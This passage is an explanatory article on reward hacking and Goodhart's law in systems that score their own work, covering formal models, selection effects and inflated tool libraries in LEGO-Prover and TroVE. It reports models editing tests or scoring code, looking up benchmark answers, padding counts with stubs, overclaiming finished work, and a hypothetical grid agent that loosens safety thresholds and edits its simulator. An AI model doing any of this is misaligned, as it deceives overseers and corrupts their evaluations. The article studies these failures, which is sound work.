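# Reward hacking and metric gaming in systems that measure themselves

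## What it means for a system to keep its own score

Reward hacking means raising a score without a matching gain in what the score was meant to measure. The term comes from machine learning, where programs learn by trying to increase a number, called a reward, and have often done so in ways nobody wanted. The same thing happens outside training when people or software use a number to decide which work to accept.

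A self-measured system is one whose score comes from output, records or judgements that the system itself produces. One example is a coding agent, a language model that edits files, runs commands and works through software tasks on its own. It may write a program, write and run the tests for it, mark the task as done in a file and then tell its user that the work is finished, so that everything in the account comes from the agent. Some agents control only the work, while somebody else owns the tests, and others control everything, including the final summary.

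### The loop

A self-measured system makes artefacts, which can be anything countable, such as a tool, file, proof, paper or report. Each artefact goes into a record, usually a log or list that the system can write to. An evaluator (a test, a program, another model or a person) decides whether the artefact counts. A report summarises the accepted work in a few lines or a single figure. Its recipient, often another piece of software, uses it to decide what to keep and what to do next, and the loop starts again. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and this work loop.

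In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness that has nearly all of these parts. A planner agent expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. A generator agent builds the features one at a time. An evaluator agent opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and grades it on several criteria, each with a hard threshold. If any grade falls below its threshold, the stage fails and the generator gets a critique. Before the generator writes any code for a stage, it and the evaluator agree on what will count as done. They communicate by writing files for each other. All three agents run on Anthropic's Claude models, and a person only has to supply the request and look at the result.

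A speaker at AI Engineer (2026), a developers' conference, listed what the record in one such harness contains: a file of features, a progress file, the code's version history, a start-up script, and flags for whether each feature passes its tests. The total number of "pass" flags is a counter, a number that goes up when an artefact or event is recorded, whatever its quality.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. The transcript is the complete record of the attempt, including everything the agent wrote, and the outcome is the state of the environment afterwards. If a travel agent program writes that it has booked a flight, that message is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. An outsider can check the database in this example, but in a system that measures itself, the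 agent may be editing the database too.

### Where the idea comes from

Goodhart's law, the best-known name for the problem, comes from central banking. In the early 1970s, central banks began to steer by monetary targets. Each country tended to choose the measure of its money stock that had most steadily tracked national income, and hence inflation, and then tried to control inflation by controlling that measure. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Looking back in *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart allowed that the oil shock and a property boom and bust might explain some of this, but he was struck that the breakdown looked worst for exactly the measures the banks had chosen as targets. This led him to remark at a conference in Sydney in 1975 that any pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when someone relies on it for control.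 People cite the remark as though it were a theorem, but Goodhart intended it as a throwaway line and based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

He also pointed out, though retellings tend to omit it, that an authority that has set a target often has an incentive to show success, so it may change its own behaviour or overlook manipulation by the people it regulates. The pressure therefore affects whoever keeps the score as well as those being scored, and in a system that measures itself, these are the same party.

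The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. He warned that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that a police force solves. A force could raise its rate by not recording complaints until it had solved them, and outsiders could hardly check, because no independent record of the complaints existed. Burglars could also earn lighter sentences by confessing to additional unsolved burglaries, in some cases probably ones they had not committed. The police forces in this example measured themselves, and the gaming distorted sentencing as well as the statistic.

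Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, later stated Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The following year the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audit in British universities, gave it the wording most people now know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In this looser sense, Goodhart's law has little to do with money and means that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once somebody makes it a target.

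AI researchers encountered the problem in programs that followed their instructions literally. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, gathered about 60 cases of behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one case, designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and they based the reward on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. The height was the proxy, the quantity that designers measure and reward in place of what they want, which here was the target of stacked blocks.

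Terminology is loose. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward gaming, reward overoptimisation, specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and reward tampering as synonyms or near relatives of reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, based on whether a system can do better on the proxy reward while doing worse on the true reward. A simple distinction works well enough for systems that measure themselves. Specification gaming is the general term for meeting the letter of a stated objective without its purpose. Reward hacking is specification gaming of a score that somebody uses to train, select or accept a system's work. An agent that pads a list to satisfy an instruction is gaming a specification. If the length of the list decides whether the agent's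 work goes into the product, the agent is also hacking a reward.

### Ten useful tools or 400 stubs

Suppose an agent has 40 hours to build a library of software tools, and its score is the number of tools created. A useful tool takes 4 hours. A stub, which is a placeholder that looks like a finished tool but does little or none of its job, takes 6 minutes. For example, a stub might be a file called "convert dates" with a tidy description at the top and code that returns whatever date it was given. In 40 hours, the agent can build 10 useful tools or 400 stubs. Skipping one useful tool frees enough time for 40 stubs, which raises the score by 39. If only the score matters, the agent never has a reason to build a useful tool. A process that keeps whatever scores higher is enough to produce this result, even without malice or understanding.

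The score can part from value in four places: the artefacts, the record, the judgement and the report.

With the 400 stubs, the problem is in the files themselves. They exist, the counter is accurate, and the log contains nothing false, but the library is useless.

The agent could also alter the record instead of the tools. It could enter one tool under 40 names, or open the file that holds the total and type a larger number, which takes much less than 6 minutes per tool. The classic case is Eurisko, a discovery program of the early 1980s. Krakovna and colleagues define reward tampering as manipulating the physical form of the objective, and they point out that every objective has one, whether it is a function stored on a computer or preferences in somebody's head. The line between tampering and other gaming is not sharp. Skalse and colleagues observe that a reward function could in principle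 penalise tampering like any other bad behaviour, provided the function's inputs reflect the effects of tampering.

Suppose the library's owner notices this and rules that a tool counts only if it works, so someone or something has to judge whether it does. An agent that writes the tests can write ones that its stubs pass, and an agent that grades its own code is likely to grade it generously. The usual remedy is a held-out test, which the system cannot see or use while it works, but keeping the test out of reach takes some care. In November 2025, NIST, the US government's standards institute, collected examples of what can go wrong. Models had changed the tests or the scoring code to get a higher score. Agents fixing bugs in a well-known benchmark had searched the project's version history for information about later versions. Models with internet search had looked up benchmark answers,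 and when the testing company Scale AI blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

The report is the last place where the score can go wrong, even if every earlier step is sound. Suppose the agent builds nine useful tools, starts on four more, correctly logs those four as unfinished, and then tells its owner that the library has 13 working tools. This is an overclaim, meaning a report of work or completion that the system's own record contradicts. Only an owner who reads the summary without opening the log would miss it.

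Wang and colleagues instead classify reward hacking by what the system exploits: surface features that please an evaluator, shortcuts that look the same as honest work when only the final answer counts, weaknesses in the evaluator itself, and the surrounding tools, logs and tests. They argue that exploitation moves along this list as systems grow more capable. Their scheme is better suited to explaining how the behaviour develops in training, but the stages of the loop are more practical for investigating a suspicious score from a particular harness, because each stage is a place to check.

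### What a rising count leaves open

Suppose the counter read 10 last week and reads 49 this week, after another 40 hours of work. The agent could have gamed it by building nine useful tools in 36 hours and 40 stubs in the remaining four. It could also have made real progress, if it now needs only about 49 minutes to build a useful tool. The number could be an ordinary error, if the agent built 10 useful tools and a faulty script logged 39 later edits as new ones. Or the agent could have done honest partial work, building nine tools and laying out 40 empty files for the following week, each marked "not yet written" at the top, which were counted because nobody had set the counter to skip them.

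The number 49 is not enough to distinguish these cases. Wang and colleagues describe the general problem as compression, in which a score reduces many different behaviours to one value, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can score the same.

Ordinary errors of this sort occur in practice. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a case in which a newer model seemed to have improved at database queries. The model had started limiting how many rows its queries returned, which was defensible and happened to avoid a bug in the harness. Much of the improvement disappeared after an Anthropic engineer fixed the bug. Calling that gaming would be a stretch. Errors can also lower a score. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better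 result than the solution the test's designers had in mind.

That last case is awkward because "found a loophole" also describes the upside-down Lego block. Krakovna and colleagues put the block at one end of a spectrum and, at the other, Move 37, with which the Go program AlphaGo surprised human experts in its match against Lee Sedol. They know of no objective way to separate the two kinds of solution. The two differ in whether the specification captured what people wanted, and one can't tell that from the behaviour without knowing what they wanted.

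A system's intention matters very little for measurement. NIST counts a solution as cheating when it violates the evaluator's intent, and does not try to establish whether the model understood, or should have understood, that it was breaking an unstated rule. This seems right, since a score of 49 is equally misleading whether it came from a scheme or a bug. Intention matters more for the repair. A faulty logging script needs fixing only once, and labelled placeholders need only a counter that ignores them. But if selection on the count produced the stubs, a rule against empty files will probably lead to files with some content, which may not be useful.

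### Why people use counters anyway

People still score systems by counting, mainly because it saves time and money. Anthropic rates automatic checks written in code as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible, but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form. Human experts give the best judgements, but they are slow and expensive. If a reviewer needed half an hour to try out each tool in a library of 400, the review would take 200 hours, five times as long as the agent spent making the tools. A counter can score the library immediately after every pass through the loop, for almost nothing.

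Counters are also often right at first. Campbell thought that school achievement tests might well be valuable indicators under ordinary teaching, but lost that value when the scores became the goal. He made the same point about Soviet factories, where the weight or number of items produced was a useful summary of productivity until planners made it the official goal. Nail factories then made the largest nails when the target was weight and the smallest when it was number. Wang and colleagues describe a similar pattern in language model training. A high proxy reward goes with real quality early on, but this connection fails under strong optimisation, which pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

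The same applies to the tool library. If nobody had scored the agent on the size of its library, a later count showing growth from five tools to ten in a week would be decent evidence that the agent had been productive.

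## Why maximising a count separates it from what it stood for

Scoring an agent on the size of its tool library can make the count a worse measure of the library's value in two ways. The agent can shift its effort towards whatever raises the count. Even if agents don't change their behaviour, keeping only the highest scorers tends to select those with the most exaggerated scores. Simple algebra shows both effects and gives some idea of when a score stays safe to use.

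### Effort moves to whatever the score rewards

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved that employees who have several tasks, some of them hard to measure, shift effort from those tasks to the ones that are easy to measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, put an AI agent in the employee's place.

Their agent has a fixed budget of effort, such as computing time, and spreads it over several dimensions of quality. More effort on a dimension always improves it, with diminishing returns. The designers care about every dimension and give dimension i a true weight wᵢ, but their score covers only some of the dimensions, with reward weights rᵢ. A number λ between 0 and 1 stands for how far the score, as opposed to the designers' real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. The agent then behaves as if each dimension had an effective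 weight:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that the score covers
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that it leaves out

Wang and Huang require only that a model behave as if it computed all of this, and they don't claim that it does. They suggest estimating λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

Suppose an agent divides 100 units of effort between adding features to a program (e₁) and making it reliable (e₂), and the program's value is √e₁ + √e₂. The two terms have equal weight, so the best split is 50/50, which gives a value of 14.14. The designers measure and reward only features, with a weight of 1, and the agent gives that reward a weight of λ = 0.8 and the program's true value a weight of 0.2. It therefore maximises 0.8√e₁ + 0.2(√e₁ + √e₂), which simplifies to √e₁ + 0.2√e₂. At the maximum, moving a little effort either way gains nothing, so 1/√e₁ = 0.2/√e₂, which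 makes e₁ 25 times as large as e₂. The split moves to about 96/4. Measured output, √e₁, rises from 7.07 to 9.81, while value falls from 14.14 to 11.77.

The damage depends heavily on how the dimensions combine. A program with many features that crashes when opened is worth nothing, so its value is closer to the product of the two terms than to their sum. If value were √e₁ × √e₂, the same shift in effort would cut it from 50 to about 19. The table repeats the calculation for other values of λ.

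| λ | Effort on features / reliability | Measured output | Value if the terms add | Value if they multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 50 | 7.07 | 14.14 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 80 / 20 | 8.94 | 13.42 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 96 / 4 | 9.81 | 11.77 | 19 |
| 0.95 | 99.75 / 0.25 | 9.99 | 10.49 | 5 |
| 1 | 100 / 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 |

When the terms add, weak pressure to raise the score reduces value only slightly. At λ = 0.5, measured output is 26% higher and value is 5% lower. Most of the loss in value comes at higher λ, where the score can rise almost no further.

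Wang and Huang prove the general result in their Proposition 1. If the score leaves out at least one dimension and λ is above 0, the agent puts at most the ideal effort into the omitted dimensions, and usually less, and total value falls short of the best possible. The proof uses a distortion index, a dimension's effective weight divided by its true weight. In the example, the index is 1 for features and 0.2 for reliability. Every omitted dimension has an index of 1 − λ, the lowest in the system.

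An agent that has divided its budget as well as it can gets the same weighted return from the last unit of effort on every dimension. If it had put more than the ideal amount into an omitted dimension, the last unit there would earn less than under the ideal split, because returns diminish. To lower the returns on the other dimensions to match, the agent would have to put more than the ideal amount into those as well, since their indices are at least as high. The total would then exceed the budget, so the agent cannot have put more than the ideal amount into an omitted dimension.

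Wang and Huang also propose computing the index before deployment to predict where a system will cut corners. Only the ratios between indices matter, so they are wrong to read an index above 1 as too much effort on a measured dimension and one below 1 as too little. If the reward weight on features drops to 0.5, the index for features becomes 0.6, which they would read as too little effort. But that is still three times the index for reliability, 0.2, and the agent spends 90 units on features and 10 on reliability. The index still correctly predicts that the dimension ranked highest gains effort and the one ranked lowest loses it.

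Proposition 1 compares the agent's split of effort with an ideal one that perhaps nobody would have achieved. Without scoring, the agent may do less work. If it spent only 60 units, split evenly, the program would be worth 10.95, less than the 11.77 from the distorted 100 units. Scoring features would then leave the designers better off despite the worse split, as it would for any evenly split effort below about 69 units. The loss also shrinks when work on a measured dimension improves an omitted one, as when tidying code for a readability score also removes bugs.

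Wang and Huang argue that reward hacking gets worse as a system gains tools. Each pair of tools can interact, so the number of things that can go wrong grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. If the testing budget grows more slowly than that, the share of dimensions under test tends to zero, and they conclude that hacking grows without bound. The arithmetic is right, but the share of dimensions tested isn't necessarily the share of value tested, because most pairs of tools may hardly matter.

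Another objection is that one end-to-end test can cover many interactions at once. The paper replies that a single score carries only one dimension of feedback. This doesn't fit the paper's own model, where the agent always maximises a single sum. The result depends on which dimensions affect that sum, so a single number equal to √e₁ + √e₂ would produce the 50/50 split.

### High scores collect large errors

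Selecting items by their score can make the score misleading even when nobody changes their behaviour in response to it. Write the score as M = G + ξ, where G is the true value of an item and ξ is the error in measuring it. A high M can come from a high G or a high ξ, so a rule that keeps high-scoring items favours both.

Suppose 1,000 programs have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. For 990 of them, the score equals the true value. For the other ten, chosen at random, a faulty test adds between 1 and 2 points to the score. The correlation between score and value is about 0.88, which most people would consider good. But the ten faulty scores take the top ten places, because no other score can exceed 1.

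| Programs kept | Of which wrongly scored | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Top 500 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Top 100 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Top 20 | 10 | 0.75 |
| Top 10 | 10 | 0.50 |

Moderate selection works very well: of the 100 programs with the highest scores, 90 are excellent and ten are bad. But the bad programs take all of the top ten places, and the average program there is no better than one picked at random, despite its far higher score.

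How common such cases are depends on how quickly extremes become rare in the distributions of value and error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked this out for several kinds of error in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Under a normal distribution (the bell curve), extremes become rare very fast, so the tail is light. Under a power law, they become rare slowly, so the tail is heavy, and a large sample can be expected to contain a few enormous errors. An extreme score requires an extreme value or an extreme error, and it will usually come from whichever has the heavier tail.

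If an item's true value and the error in its score are both normal, independent and equally spread, an item that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better and 2 points luckier. The score exaggerates how good the item is, but a higher score still means a better item on average. Among the top scorers, the correlation between score and value shrinks towards zero, though extremely slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) classes this as the benign case, where the score becomes less informative near the top but value still approaches its maximum. In the weak case, expected value stays below a ceiling short of the maximum, however strict the selection. In the strong case, expected value falls to its minimum.

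The 2024 paper used "strong" and "weak" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when value is bounded and an independent error follows a power law, expected value first rises and then falls back to its unselected average, much as in the table above. They called this strong because score and value become negatively correlated among the top scorers. By the 2025 definitions it is weak, because expected value does not fall below that average.

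They also give a rough rule for heavy-tailed errors. With a correlation of 0.9 between score and value, keeping less than about the top 49% can be counterproductive. With 0.99 the limit is about 14%, and keeping only the top 1% would need a correlation of 0.99995, which few real scores come close to. But if value has a heavier tail than the error, the score becomes more trustworthy towards the top. For example, if a handful of discoveries are worth thousands of times more than the rest and errors stay modest, the highest scores will mostly reflect real value.

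All of this assumes that the error is unrelated to the value. If the two are linked but still jointly normal, not much changes, since Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula implies that a score initially correlated positively with value will keep selecting for higher value. In one of their heavy-tailed examples, however, large errors occur mostly on low-value items, and selecting on the score drives expected value down to zero, its minimum. Oddly, the fall is faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter, because a given large error then implies an even lower value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which expected value falls without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of value.

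Linked errors, in which the same flaw raises the score and lowers the value, are the main concern in a system that measures itself. For example, a stub takes little effort to add to a count because it leaves out the function, but that omission also makes it less valuable. The effort model explains why a system would make many such items, and selecting for a high count then keeps them.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulated recommender shows that a measure can correlate well with a goal and still be a bad thing to maximise. The program suggests content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it has already shown, and the measure underestimates this drift. Over 100,000 candidate settings, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. But the setting that scored highest on the measure reached only 986 on the goal, while the best setting reached 56,539. One wrong constant was enough to produce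 this gap, though the simulation isn't evidence about real recommenders and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present it as such.

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted failures like these into four variants in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Regressional Goodhart is the ordinary exaggeration in the normal case, where selecting for a score also selects for luck. Extremal Goodhart occurs when scores reach a range where the old relationship no longer holds, as with the faulty tests. Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy correlates with the target but doesn't cause it. For example, reliable programs often have many tests, but adding empty tests doesn't make a program reliable. Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals who responds to the measure. The effort model is closest to this variant, although its agent needn't be hostile and only directs effort to where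 it is rewarded.

### Two definitions of a hackable proxy

Skalse and colleagues give a formal definition in terms of policies, which are rules for choosing actions that may involve chance. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, one of which does better on the proxy and the other on the true reward. The definition doesn't require that any system would ever move from one policy to the other.

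Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the robot gets a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the reward is incomplete but safe, because no choice of rooms earns more reward than another while being worth less to the owner. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, the reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much to the owner.

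Even a reward that is safe when robots act predictably can fail when they act by chance. Suppose one robot cleans the attic with a probability of 10% and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. Under a reward that counts only the attic and bedroom, the first robot scores higher, with an average of 0.1 against 0, although it is worth only 0.1 to the owner and the second is worth 1.

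The same trick works against almost any proxy. Suppose a policy's true value lies 70% of the way from the worst policy to the best, but its proxy score lies only 40% of the way. A lottery that follows the best policy with a probability of 55% and the worst policy otherwise averages 55% on both scales, so it beats the policy on the proxy but has a lower true value. Ruling this out requires the two percentages to agree for every policy, so the proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The only exception is a constant proxy, which can't help choose between policies because it gives them all the same score.

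This lottery uses a single coin toss at the start. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that make a new random choice in each situation, and also for the set of all policies within a fixed distance of the optimum, so discarding bad policies doesn't help. However, for any finite list of policies with some real variety in behaviour, there is a proxy that never reverses the true ranking and is neither constant nor a perfect copy of it. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find this proxy without knowing the true reward.

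The definition is very strict, as they admit. Under it, a dish-washing robot's reward would be hackable merely because the robot could in principle solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking by comparison with a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before it is tuned on ratings. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the reference policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy achieves lower true reward than the reference policy.

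One test uses a traffic simulator with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true aim is to minimise total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed, which goes with shorter commutes when people drive normally. Cars optimised for average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never moved. The true reward, which counts time lost as a negative number, fell from about −2,280 under the reference policy to about −57,400.

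The two definitions can disagree about the program with 96 units of effort on features. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, a score that counts only features is hackable, because the 96/4 split beats 50/50 on the score but loses on value. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on how the agent spent its effort before. The feature score has caused hacking if the agent used to spend 100 units evenly, but not if it used to spend 60 units evenly, because value has then gone up. Their definition is the better guide for someone deciding whether to start using a score, because it addresses whether things will get worse. A guarantee against every possible reversal would require Skalse and colleagues' stricter definition.

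### How far to push a proxy

Both definitions leave open how much optimisation it takes to do harm. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this for reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer. They treated a large reward model's scores as the true ratings and trained other reward models on its preferences to serve as proxies. As they optimised harder against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

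In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues try to explain the shape of these curves. They studied best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. Raising n means optimising harder. They compare the outcome to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

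The main theorem states that true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation intensifies. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If this holds, anyone who found a peak could stop searching.

The theorem is too broad as stated, because it covers any bounded true reward. As a counterexample, suppose answers are ranked by proxy score, and those between the 70th and 90th percentiles and in the top 0.1% are worth 1, while all the others are worth 0. A single random answer averages about 0.20. Best-of-5 averages 0.43, best-of-45 averages 0.05 and best-of-1,000 averages 0.63, so the curve turns twice. The proof relies on another theorem, which limits how often an average can change sign as the sampling becomes more selective. That theorem applies to a fixed function, but the function in this proof changes with n, the number of answers sampled.

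The conclusion holds for best-of-n if true quality has a single peak as the proxy score rises, which is plausible for many reward models. But a single peak isn't safe to assume. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also found a curve that rose, fell and rose again in numerical work on one type of skewed error, though they warn that the computation may not be reliable.

Khalaf and colleagues also ran experiments similar to Gao's. They trained small proxies on preferences from a larger model, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. As selection by the proxy increased, true reward rose and then fell in some runs, while in others it fell from the start, so the best choice was not to select at all. Their method for finding the stopping point needs true scores for a sample of answers.

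Another way to limit the damage is to stay close to familiar behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward over the reference policy, with gains in standard deviations:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from the old one. The bound holds only if the new policy stays within situations that the reference policy also meets. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² of 1.44, true reward must have improved by at least 0.35. If χ² is 4 for the same proxy gain, the bound is −0.25, so true reward may have fallen.

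In the traffic simulator, the best version of this penalty raised the true reward to about −1,150, roughly half the loss under the reference policy. Training directly on the true reward reached −930. So the proxy that had led a policy to jam the on-ramps worked quite well when the policy had to stay close to normal driving.

### Is reward hacking inevitable?

People who call reward hacking inevitable may mean that optimising a score will not produce the best possible work, that optimising it hard enough will leave things worse than before, or that the result will be a disaster. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

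For most real tasks, maximising a score will almost certainly not produce the best possible work. Proposition 1 shows why. It applies when the score leaves out something of value, the agent responds to the score, and the dimensions of the work compete for a limited budget. These conditions are hard to avoid, though Wang and Huang mention formal verification as a possible exception, since a proof checker may cover everything that matters. But falling short of the ideal is a modest failing that employers generally accept.

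Maximising a score leaves less real value than before only if one of three further conditions holds: chasing the score loses more value than the extra effort adds, the score's errors have heavy tails, or high scores go with low value. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Alexander Pan and colleagues (2022), who deliberately built flawed proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in only five.

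Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that for general-purpose AI the strong case is nonetheless a plausible default. Nobody can write down everything people want from such a system, so nobody can know the tail of the error. The error can also grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy ignores, which makes a thin tail unlikely. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation as a matter of principle, because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

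This argument is not a proof, and its weak step is inferring that the errors probably have a heavy tail when their tail is unknown. Many ignored dimensions give errors more room to grow, but that doesn't show that they outgrow the value, which may have a heavy tail of its own. The point about the peak's location is stronger, at least for broad aims. Khalaf and colleagues can find the peak because they have true scores for a sample. Such scores are often available for a narrow task, but it is unclear what they would be for an aim like "satisfy human preferences".

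In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that maximising a measure like this can end in disaster. They imagine a very capable coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent could do little harm, because nobody would accept its changes to the code.

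They prove that a fixed objective based on outcomes is safe under full optimisation only if it carries enough information about what people want. The minimum amount of information is the product of two numbers, one that grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer and one that grows as any particular outcome becomes harder to reach. They suggest that an objective for the coding agent might need terabytes of information for each of millions or billions of outcomes.

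That figure depends on the values assumed. Suppose acceptable performance is 0.5, optimising an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01 (with an allowance for its spread), and a capable agent could reach any given outcome one time in a million. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits, less than 300 kilobytes. One gets terabytes per outcome only by assuming that acceptable outcomes are astronomically rare. The basic theorem also assumes that learning the worth of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets outcomes within a group share a value, but learning one group's value still reveals nothing about another's. People and trained models generalise much better than that, so the theorem is a poor basis for estimating how much an objective has to specify.

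The same paper contains a more hopeful result, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law. However tight the limit on how much information a proxy can carry, some proxy within that limit will improve on the uninformed starting point if it is optimised by the right, limited amount. The main condition is that the policies that look equally good at the start actually differ in quality. The theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and amount of optimisation exist, so designers still have to find them.

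A proxy stays useful in a fair range of circumstances. It helps if the easiest way to raise the score is to do the work, if errors are small compared with the differences in value, and if selection is mild enough that the best items still outnumber the mistakes. A count of tools badly fails the first condition, because a stub takes much less work than a working tool.

The score keeps rising both before and after the real value of the work peaks, so nobody can tell from the score alone whether the pressure to raise it has gone too far. Somebody has to assess the real value of a sample of the work. In a system that measures itself, the easiest option is to have the system grade the sample, but those grades may contain the same errors as the score.

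## Inflated counts of tools, discoveries and other output

A tool count can mislead even when every tool works. *LEGO-Prover* (2023) describes a theorem-proving system that built a library of 22,532 lemmas, small proved results meant to help with larger proofs. A proof checker accepted every lemma, so none were stubs. But when three researchers later examined the published solutions, they found only one lemma that appeared word for word in two solutions.

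### How a program builds a library

Library learning means keeping parts of earlier solutions so that later problems take less work. LEGO-Prover tried this on miniF2F, a set of 488 high-school competition problems. It writes its proofs in Isabelle, a formal language with a checker that accepts only valid steps.

The system has two halves, a prover and an evolver, that run side by side. The prover rewrites an English proof as short steps and lists lemmas that might help. It searches the library for similar lemmas, and a language model then uses those to write the whole Isabelle proof. Lemmas that the checker accepts go into the library, while the statements of lemmas that fail go onto a list of requests. The evolver tries to prove the requests and also rewrites stored lemmas, for example to make them more general. These rewrites supplied 51% of the library, while the prover's own proofs supplied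 only 11%.

LEGO-Prover solved 50.0% of the test problems, compared with 45.5% for the best earlier method. In a shorter run on the 244 validation problems, it solved 50.4% with its library of stored lemmas and 47.1% without it, a difference of eight problems. Its developers took this difference as evidence that the library helps.

TroVE (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024) stores Python functions instead of lemmas. For each question, a language model writes 15 programs. Five must import a function from the library, five must create a new one, and five must ignore the library. TroVE runs all the programs and picks the most common answer, preferring the simplest program in a tie. If the winning program contains a new function, TroVE adds it to the library.

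Every 200 questions, TroVE also deletes any function used fewer than ½ log₁₀(n) times, where n is the number of questions so far. At 200 questions the threshold is 1.15, so a function needs at least two uses to be kept. This keeps the library small. On 5,376 questions about tables, TroVE kept ten functions and answered 47% correctly, while a version that wrote fresh functions for every question produced 3,175 and answered 36% correctly. The same model answered 43% correctly with no extra functions.

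The model therefore did worse when it wrote 3,175 functions than when it wrote none. Wang, Neubig and Fried suspect that having so many options confused it, but this doesn't fit their set-up, because in this version the model handled each question separately and never saw the functions it had written for the others. It seems more likely that writing a function first distracted the model on these questions.

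### Counting reuse

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked whether either system used its library as intended. They counted a lemma as reused n times if it appeared in n + 1 solutions, excluding the first appearance because a lemma that helps with only one problem is just a part of that proof. They searched for exact copies and then, to allow for small edits, for the lemma's name alone.

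LEGO-Prover's developers released logs of the final, successful attempt at each solved problem. In these attempts, the prover was given only 1,233 lemmas, about 6% of the library. One lemma was reused verbatim and six were reused by name, none of them more than once.

TroVE's logs weren't available, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran it on 3,201 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Excluding import statements, the final libraries held 15 functions, and four of the seven subjects had none. Functions were reused in correct solutions only three times, once for a test for perfect squares and twice for a test for prime numbers. A programmer could write either test in a minute or find it in a standard package.

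They then disabled reuse. For LEGO-Prover, they gave each problem its own library, so that nothing could pass from one problem to another. Over two trials on 12 problems, this version solved one problem fewer than the original. For TroVE, they replaced the five attempts that import a function with more attempts of the other two kinds, keeping the total at 15. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, and the rise was statistically significant in two.

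They suggested that LEGO-Prover's reported gains may come from retrying failed lemmas rather than from reuse, and TroVE's from taking a majority vote over many attempts.

The TroVE result is fairly convincing, but the LEGO-Prover experiment is weak. A library has little chance to show a benefit on 12 problems, and the logs don't show whether the evolver reused lemmas when making others. The problems may also have had little in common. After reading through MATH, the researchers suspected that its questions are too diverse for a library of Python functions to help much, since standard packages already cover the parts the questions share. They leave open whether the same systems could build a useful library from more repetitive tasks.

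### Lemmas as worked examples

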